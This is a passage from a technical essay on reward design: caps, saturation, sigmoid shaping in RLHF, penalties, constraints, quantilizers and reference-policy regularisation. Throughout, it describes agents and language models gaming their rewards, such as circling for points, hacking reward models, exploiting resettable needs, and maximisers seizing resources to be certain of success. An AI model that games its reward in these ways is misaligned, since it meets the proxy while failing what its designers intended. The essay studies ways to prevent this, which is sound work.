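Designers can make exploits such as the fake 50-fold speed-up less rewarding by capping or saturating each term in the reward. A cap stops a term from rising past a set level, while saturation makes each further unit of a feature add less reward than the last. Both keep the reward readable but change which behaviour scores highest.

### Dividing a budget

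Suppose an agent divides a budget of 10 among three features, a, b and c. The designer cares about all three, but the reward mentions only a and b. Under the reward 3 ln a + 2 ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, increasing a adds reward at a rate of 3/a, and increasing b adds it at a rate of 2/b. The agent gains by shifting budget between a and b until the two rates are equal, which happens at a = 6 and b = 4, leaving nothing for c.

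| Reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 ln a + 2 ln b | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 ln a + 3 ln b | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| min(a, 4) + min(b, 4) | At least 4 | At least 4 | Anything from 0 to 2 |

With logarithms, swapping the weights moves the optimum from (6, 4) to (4, 6) instead of to the opposite corner. A designer who gets the weights approximately right will therefore get close to the intended balance. Armstrong similarly found that diminishing returns favour compromise between uncertain goals.

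How well this protects b depends on the curve. Since ln b falls without limit as b approaches zero, the agent never gives b up entirely. A programmer may prefer ln(1 + b), which avoids the infinite penalty at zero. With weights of 3 and 2, that changes little (the optimum is a = 6.2 and b = 3.8). But with weights of 30 and 2, the agent puts the whole budget into a, because even at a = 10, a still adds reward at a rate of 30/11, or about 2.7 per unit, while b never adds more than 2 per unit.

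Neither curve protects c, because both are strictly increasing and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies.

The theorem does not apply to the capped reward in the last row. That reward reaches its maximum of 8 with 8 units of budget, and the other 2 units have no effect on it. The agent therefore has no reason to take those 2 units from c or to spend them on c, so a minor incentive can decide where they go. For example, if the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, a reward of 8 is worth 7.2 after 10 steps and 6.5 after 20, so the agent will use the spare budget to finish sooner if it can.

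The caps also have to be low enough for the budget. Caps of 6 on both features would take 12 units to fill, so c would again get nothing. The designer therefore has to know roughly what the agent can achieve. Unusually, a more capable agent may do less harm here. An agent with a budget of 20 can fill both caps of 4 with 12 units left. To fill the same caps, an agent with a budget of 8 has to leave c with nothing.

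Capping works only if every term has a cap, because capping just the main term can shift most of the agent's effort to a minor one. Under min(a, 4) + 0.01b, an agent with 10 units to allocate puts 4 into a and the other 6 into b, despite b's tiny weight.

### Caps on each step and caps on the total

A cap of 5 on each step's reward limits what the agent can receive in one step, but still gives it an incentive to make the run longer. A cap of 100 on the run's total reward removes that incentive once the agent has spent 20 steps at the maximum.

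| Steps earning 5 each | Total with a cap of 5 per step | Total with an added cap of 100 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 |

A cap limits how much reward an agent can get from an exploit, but it doesn't determine which behaviour earns that reward. A per-step cap wouldn't have stopped the racing boat from circling in its lagoon, because each lap would still have added reward. With a total cap, further laps would eventually have added nothing, but the boat could have reached the cap in the lagoon without racing at all.

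A per-step cap can create a new exploit. Suppose a robot on a slope earns 1 for each metre it moves towards its goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. If it climbs five metres in five steps and then rolls back five metres in a single step, its total reward is 0. If the designer limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1, the penalty for rolling back falls to 1, and the robot gains 4 from the same loop. Clipping potential-based bonuses removes their guarantee in the same way, because the gains and losses no longer cancel.

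### What clipping did to Atari agents

The best-known per-step cap comes from DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent that learned to play many Atari games. DQN clipped every change in the score to between −1 and 1. DeepMind did this so that the same training setup would work for games with very different score scales, not to prevent exploits. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent trained this way optimizes a handcrafted objective instead of the one used to evaluate it.

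van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, examined what happened without the clipping. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but clipping makes both worth 1. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts. An agent trained on the real scores learned to hunt them, and scored higher.

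In Time Pilot, the clipped agent did better. It shot at anything that moved, while the unclipped agent went straight for a valuable mothership and advanced to the next level, which earned many points quickly but fewer in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping happened to compensate for this short horizon, a separate flaw in the training objective.

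Removing the clipping alone would have made training unworkable. Across 95% of the games, the typical size of the training updates varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, and by almost ten thousand with it. Pop-Art, the method used instead of clipping, keeps rescaling the values that the network learns to predict, which reduced the variation to a factor of less than a hundred. The resulting agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games. The median improvement was 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because scores rose sharply in a few games.

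The clipped reward was itself a proxy for the score, and it worked well where the two happened to agree, so these results don't suggest that clipping protects against exploits. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size suits the design of many Atari games.

Later agents mostly kept the distinction between large and small rewards. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant approach became compressing the agent's estimates of future reward, as Agent57 does. Some researchers instead limited the reward itself with a smooth curve. In the DeepMind Lab environments, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used one that turns a reward of 1 into 3.8 and a reward of 10 into 5.0, the curve's maximum.

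### Saturating the total

With a cap on each step, the reward function still assigns one number to each state and action, so the return remains linear in visit counts. Saturating a whole run's totals breaks this linearity. Suppose a robot does one of two jobs in each run, producing either 10 units of a or 10 units of b, and the designer wants a balance. Let A and B be the run's totals of a and b.

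| Policy | Average totals | √ of average A + √ of average B | Average of √A + √B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the first job | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Always do the second job | (0, 10) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Toss a coin | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The objective in the third column is not linear in visit counts. If it were, the coin-tossing robot would score 3.16, halfway between the other two, instead of 4.47. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies objectives like this one, which are curved functions of the visit counts, and shows that for some of them no fixed reward for states and actions has the same best policies. That is true here because any fixed reward has at least one deterministic policy among its best, while only the coin toss is best under this objective.

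Their solution is to keep changing the reward during training. In this example, the reward per unit of a feature can be the slope of the square-root curve at that feature's average total so far. If the policies so far have averaged 9 units of a and 1 of b, the next reward is 1/6 per unit of a and 1/2 per unit of b. The agent trains on that reward, the averages change, and the process repeats. The average of all the policies approaches the optimum. A person can still read the formula √A + √B, but the reward the agent receives depends on the history of training.

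The last column of the table shows that the coin-tossing robot balances a and b only on average, and neglects one of them completely in every run. A designer who wants balance within each run has to apply the curve to that run's actual totals. The best action then depends on what the agent has already collected, so the state must include a running total, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the stock. Without discounting, an ordinary per-step reward can then cap the total at 100 by staying unchanged until the total reaches 100 and being zero afterward. The return is linear in visit counts again, but over a much larger set of states.

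The larger set of states makes learning harder. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained agents to finish with exactly a chosen total reward. In a small grid, a single agent could hit eight targets between −8 and 7 with an average error of at most 0.15. In 25-second games of Pong, with later points discounted, a target of −4 gave an average of −3.97 and a target of 2 gave 1.90, but a target of 4 gave only 2.26. The researchers suspect the training data contained too little that was useful for reaching 4. They couldn't get the Pong results without rewriting the running totals in the recorded games to cover a wider range.

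### Working on after the cap

A cap on the total reward gives the agent a point at which to stop only if the agent knows it has reached the cap. Suppose a robot makes crates that are inspected after the run, and each crate has a 90% chance of passing. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each crate that passes, up to ten.

| Crates made | Expected reward | Gain from the last crate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.000 | 0.900 |
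| 12 | 9.859 | 0.272 |
| 13 | 9.958 | 0.100 |
| 14 | 9.989 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 9.997 | 0.008 |

The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the robot does best to keep making crates as long as it has time and materials. If it could see each inspection result immediately, it would stop as soon as ten crates had passed.

Doubts about what has already happened have the same effect. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have made ten, it always gains more by becoming more certain than by doing nothing. An all-or-nothing goal doesn't help. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Turning all reachable matter into pink cars gives the highest expected score if it makes success even slightly more probable.

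One response is to change how the agent uses the reward. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer, which is content with a set level of expected utility. With a target of 9, such a robot could stop after ten crates. But making 15 crates also meets the target, and the objection on Arbital is that a rule like this allows restraint but doesn't rule out extreme solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning also doesn't produce a satisficer, since it pushes towards the highest expected return.

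A much simpler fix is to penalize effort. With a penalty of 0.05 per crate, the robot stops at 13, because the fourteenth would add only 0.031 to its reward. Real agents usually face discounting, time limits or energy constraints that have a similar effect. Residual effort is therefore a minor waste for most present-day robots, but a more serious worry for an agent with vast resources and no penalty for using them.

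### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

Language models provide the best evidence that limiting a reward can reduce hacking. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming a reward model's scores before using them to train a language model. The one they recommend is

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r is the score of the new answer and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same question from the model before this training. This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, gives 0.50 for a tie. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88, a lead of 4 earns 0.98, and no lead can earn more than 1.

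The sigmoid makes rare accidental high scores much less attractive. Suppose one way of answering always leads by 2 points, and another leads by 10 points a quarter of the time and otherwise ties. The second has a higher average lead, 2.5 points, but its average reward after the sigmoid is only 0.63, compared with 0.88 for the first. If the second always led by 10 points, its average reward would be almost 1.00, higher than the first's. The sigmoid never stops rising, so it preserves the reward model's ranking of individual answers, including its mistakes.

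In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data. Another AI model then compared its answers from before and after this training, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean no change.

| Transformation of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
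| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping failed to reduce hacking. Its limits follow the running average, so they probably rose with the scores and never constrained the model. In a separate test, fixed ceilings, such as counting any score above 5 as 5, reduced hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more.

The shape of the curve also mattered. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid that stays nearly flat until the lead approaches 3 points and then rises abruptly. The model improved slowly at first, because early progress barely raised the reward, and it later hacked the reward. A bounded reward can therefore slow learning and still allow hacking if the designer puts the steep part in the wrong place.

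Some of the benefit seems to come from steadier training rather than from removing the incentive to hack. The training method in the main experiment uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a method without a critic. It also made no clear difference for one of the four models tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse even with the untransformed score.

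Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best performance reached during training. Its main advantage is that good performance lasts longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. Two people also compared 200 pairs of answers from a sigmoid-trained model and the same model before that training. They preferred the trained model 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues did not repeat this check on a model trained without the sigmoid, so it is better evidence that the AI judge is reliable than that the sigmoid helps.

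### Flat regions and badly placed caps

Above a cap, good and bad actions earn the same reward. An agent may then act at random, as one did in a grid tested by Ávila Pires and colleagues. It earned credit only for the amount by which its total exceeded a high target. After an unlucky first step, the target was out of reach, so every action had the same value and the agent moved at random. That agent was below a target rather than above a cap, but in both cases the reward gives no reason to prefer one action over another. If an agent above a cap has something else to gain, it will turn to that instead, like the managers in Healy's study who saved income for the next year once they had reached their bonus cap.

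The designer also has to set the cap at the right level. In the timing example, a cap of 3 on the rewarded speed-up cuts the trick's reward from 50 to 3, but the honest solution, which doubles the speed, still earns only 2. The two tie only if the cap is 2 or lower, and a cap that low gives the agent no reason to find an honest solution that triples the speed. The designer therefore has to know how much honest work can achieve, which is often what they hoped the agent would discover.

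### Rewarding a target range

A designer can avoid indifference above the cap by penalizing any excess. In the budget example, the reward −(a − 4)² − (b − 4)² is highest when a and b are both exactly 4, but it still doesn't direct the remaining 2 units to c. Such objectives are often called homeostatic, after the way a body regulates its temperature. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines homeostatic reward as the reduction in an agent's deviation from its set points.

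An objective with a clear target doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple control tasks of 100 steps, with ten trials per model. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity within 10 units of a target. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed and lost 10 points per step for each unit outside that range. Another task rewarded two totals logarithmically. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into pushing one quantity ever higher, even though this lowered their reward.

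This is limited evidence about reward design. Both models are old and small by current standards, and nobody trained them on these rewards, which appeared only as text in the conversation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly repeating their own earlier actions. A failure of that kind would be weak evidence about whether the target was well chosen.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a bounded reward. Each agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" was the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell. Gains and losses cancel over a run, much as they do with potential-based bonuses, so no behaviour could earn more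 than 0.75 in total from reducing drive. Reaching the goal quickly earned almost 1 more.

Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. They learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action, even though reaching the goal would have earned them more reward. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents instead collected over 90% of the 0.75 available from their needs and otherwise acted almost at random.

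Resetting the needs probably removed the rewards for finding the key and the door, which would have guided the agent to the goal. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with resettable needs learned it in only 1.

The bound limited one kind of exploit. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event and no limit on repeats, the agents exploited it in all 20 runs, making about 297 pick-ups per episode. But the bounded reward guided exploration less well. With only the need for new views, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. With a standard novelty bonus, they learned it in 17 of 20.

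Penalizing the reset action worked much better than relying on the bound. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in all 20, although in 7 of those runs the agent still used the action at least once per episode.

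## Penalties, constraints and limits on optimization

Many penalties, like Metoyer's on the reset action, have almost no effect until their weight reaches a certain size. The shape of the penalty determines whether the behaviour then changes gradually or all at once.

### The shape of a penalty

Suppose an agent divides 10 units between a and b under the reward 3a + 2b. It puts everything into a, but the designer would prefer about 5. Subtracting a linear penalty λa, and writing b as 10 − a, gives

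3a + 2(10 − a) − λa = 20 + (1 − λ)a.

While λ is below 1, more a is always better, so the agent stays at a = 10. Once λ passes 1, less a is always better, so the agent jumps to a = 0. The table compares this with a quadratic penalty and with a penalty on only the part of a above 5.

| λ | a under λa | a under λa² | a under λ × (excess above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
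| 0.9 | 10 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 |

A linear penalty lowers the weight on a from 3 to 3 − λ. The reward is still linear, so the penalty can only move the agent from one corner to another.

Under the quadratic penalty, each further unit of a adds a larger penalty than the last, and the agent stops where the marginal penalty, 2λa, equals the net gain of 1. Small errors in λ then have small effects. With λ = 0.12 instead of 0.1, the agent stops at 4.2 instead of 5. But a reader can't tell from "0.1a²" alone that the agent will stop at 5, because that also depends on the other weights. If a had a weight of 4, the agent would stop at 10 under the same penalty.

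With the penalty on the excess, the number 5 appears in the reward, and any λ above 1 gives exactly that result.

The shape of the penalty also explains why the docking robot never slowed down. Over a 2-metre trip at constant speed v, a penalty of 0.1 × speed adds up to 0.2 whatever v is. A penalty of k × speed² adds up to 2kv, which makes the robot's total reward −2/v − 2kv. This is highest at v = 1/√k, or 0.2 metres per second when k = 25. If the robot can vary its speed, it does better still by slowing down as it nears the dock, as the designer wanted. The reward subtracts the current distance, so each extra second lowers the total by less when the robot is close. At distance d, its best speed is √(d/k), which for k = 25 falls from 0.28 metres per second at 2 metres to 0.1 at 25 centimetres.

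### Penalties and hard constraints

A hard constraint sets a limit separately from the reward, as in maximizing 3a + 2b subject to a ≤ 5. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for any non-negotiable requirement.

One of their reasons is that the sudden jump also happens with nonlinear rewards. In their example, a system chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. A system that instead minimizes cos x + c × sin x chooses 90 degrees when c is below 1 and 0 degrees when c is above 1. No value of c gives 30 degrees, because minimizing a weighted sum skips any part of the trade-off curve that bulges away from low values of both terms.

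Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty weights are hard to tune. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest gave at least 75%. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings from the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run.

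Their remaining argument, which matters most for readable rewards, is that anyone can check a limit such as "at most 5" against the trained agent. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement as surely as raising the limit would, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a system can meet a constraint in training and break it afterwards. They also exempt penalties that apply only to violations, such as the one in the table's last column.

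### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to enforce a constraint is to treat λ as a penalty weight that changes. After each round of training, the method raises λ if the agent exceeded the limit and lowers it if the agent had room to spare:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (a − 5)).

With a step size of 0.08, and an agent that fully optimizes the reward in each round, the budget example goes like this:

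| Round | λ | Agent's choice of a | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.2 |

From then on the agent alternates between 10 and 0. Its average is close to 5, but it never chooses 5. In real training the agent changes more gradually, and damping the updates can help. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain updates don't converge on the angle problem, while damped updates found the right answer at every limit they tested.

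Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the constraints are met. A robot monitors two regions joined by a middle area. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise stay in the middle as much as possible. From the middle it has to enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back. Tossing a coin at every choice is optimal and splits the robot's time equally between the three places. But under any fixed weighting, a policy that involves no chance is among the best, and such a policy ends up monitoring only one region.

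Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the robot the current weights as an input and keep updating them after training. When the robot neglects a region, that region's weight rises until the robot goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the robot meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible result.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a method for language models, uses a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit instead of adjustable weights. The paper argues that adjustable weights guarantee safety only for the average of many policies, and that the parameters of a large model can't be averaged. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weights but seeks a guarantee for the final policy.

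### Holding each part of a reward at its useful level

Constraints can also keep an agent from optimizing a proxy past the point where it stops being useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One part of the reward compared the reply's wording with that of a human's reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety as the true objective.

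Training the model on either part of the reward alone raised the true objective and then lowered it. The turning point is called the proxy point. Because the two parts are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better as a target.

They tried several ways of using these levels. The most successful kept the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each part of the reward exactly at its proxy point. Under this rule, the weight on a part can turn negative, so the model loses reward for overshooting, whereas a cap would only have stopped it from gaining more. Requiring each part to be *at least* at its proxy point did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score kept rising past its target.

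Both methods beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many trial runs to choose the fixed weights as to find the proxy points. The exact-target method also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

The evidence comes from one small model and a reward with only two parts. The method also requires some access to the true objective, since finding a proxy point means measuring where quality starts to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the proxy points within a single run, but they still had to measure the true objective during the search.

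*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reran the method with a language model as the reward. It reports that the curve that kept the weights between −1 and 1 also slowed their adjustment, so the weights stayed high too long after the model met its targets. The paper replaced the curve with simple clipping.

### Quantilizers

Penalties and constraints change what the agent searches for, while other remedies, such as early stopping, keep the same proxy and limit the search. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

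Picking from the top tenth makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before, and no action can gain more than that. In general, an action's probability rises by a factor of at most 1/q. For any kind of harm, whether or not the reward mentions it,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour.

In the example of the delivery drone that scored highest by dropping its parcel, suppose human pilots drop one parcel in a thousand and each broken parcel costs 100.

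| Fraction q | Flights that drop the parcel | Expected cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the pilots) | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 |

In the worst case, the harmful action also has the highest proxy score. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher proxy score than a quantilizer. Best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

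The bound depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is, and it weakens quickly over repeated decisions. If a robot quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the value that the proxy leaves out. Without one, only imitation is safe, since ordinary behaviour may be acceptable only because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

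Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with simple proxies:

- A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, and the proxy was how far right it was. The fully optimized agent stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The optimized agent fell over.
- In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, but the designer didn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers. The optimized agent trapped it.

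Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks and prevented the worst exploits. They clearly beat plain imitation of people, which ignores the proxy, only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can also subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proposes the objective

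proxy return − λ√χ²,

where χ² compares visit counts. To compute it, take the ratio of the agent's visit count to the reference policy's for each state and action, average these ratios over the agent's own behaviour, and subtract 1. A drone that always does what pilots do once in a thousand flights has a ratio of 1,000, so χ² is 999. The KL divergence, which is the usual measure in language-model training, is only 6.9 in this case, so it deters rare behaviour less strongly.

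The reason for this penalty is a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r,

provided the agent never does anything that the reference policy never does. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1.8. If √χ² is 2, the true reward rises by at least (1.8 − 1.6)/0.6, or 0.33. If √χ² is 3, the bound is −1, and the true reward may have fallen.

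*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalty on hand-written rewards in four environments: Pan and colleagues' traffic and epidemic simulators, a version of the insulin task in which the proxy is cost and the true objective is health, and a small tomato-watering game. In the game, the robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

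| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visit counts turned a large loss into a gain on every task. Penalizing differences in action probabilities, as language-model training usually does, failed on two tasks. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time and look almost the same at each step, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which shows up in visit counts.

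These results are for the best penalty weight. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that this weight was chosen using the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. A designer without that information should expect worse results.

### A feature that nobody listed

Suppose the agent now divides its 10 units among a, b and c, but the reward is still 3a + 2b because the designer forgot c. The true value is √a + √b + √c, which is highest, at 5.48, when the three are equal. In the last two rows, the agent may move only 3 units away from a reference allocation.

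| Remedy | a | b | c | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Penalty of 0.1a² | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Constraint: a at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Stay near (3, 3, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5.18 |
| Stay near (1, 1, 8) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5.24 |

The penalty and the constraint improve the balance between a and b, but the agent still takes everything from c. To protect c, the designer would have to know that it matters and write a term or a limit for it. *Correlated Proxies* similarly argues that constraints in general move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

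Limiting how far a policy can depart from the reference policy protects c even when c isn't specified, because the reference policy already preserves some of it. In the traffic task, the proxy had no term against parking on the ramp, but the reference policy drove like a person, and people rarely stop there indefinitely.

The limit protects the true value only partly, and it can also restrict improvement. Starting from (3, 3, 4), the true value falls from 5.46 to 5.18 because the agent uses its whole allowance to take from c. Starting from the poorer reference (1, 1, 8), the value rises from 4.83 to 5.24, but the limit keeps the agent from reaching the best allocation. The penalty on visit counts seems to have a similar effect in the epidemic task, where it achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with about 85% in the traffic and insulin tasks.

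The remedies that protect features the reward doesn't list are also the hardest to read. A fixed penalty adds one term to the reward, and a constraint adds one line. If the constraint's weight adjusts during training, a person can still read the limit, but the reward at any moment depends on earlier training. A quantilizer's proxy and fraction q are readable, but the ordinary behaviour it samples from is harder to read because it is a collection of recordings or a model of them.

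The penalty on visit counts is the least readable, because a neural network has to estimate it by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. That network can also be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that the original version trained it too little, so agents still went to places that the reference policy never visited. More training greatly reduced these visits.

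The same work trains the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. To recover some readability, one version requires that reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can read the worst-case weights to see which features the agent is most likely to sacrifice. This version performed best when the list of features was right, but its performance declined when the true reward included features not on the list.
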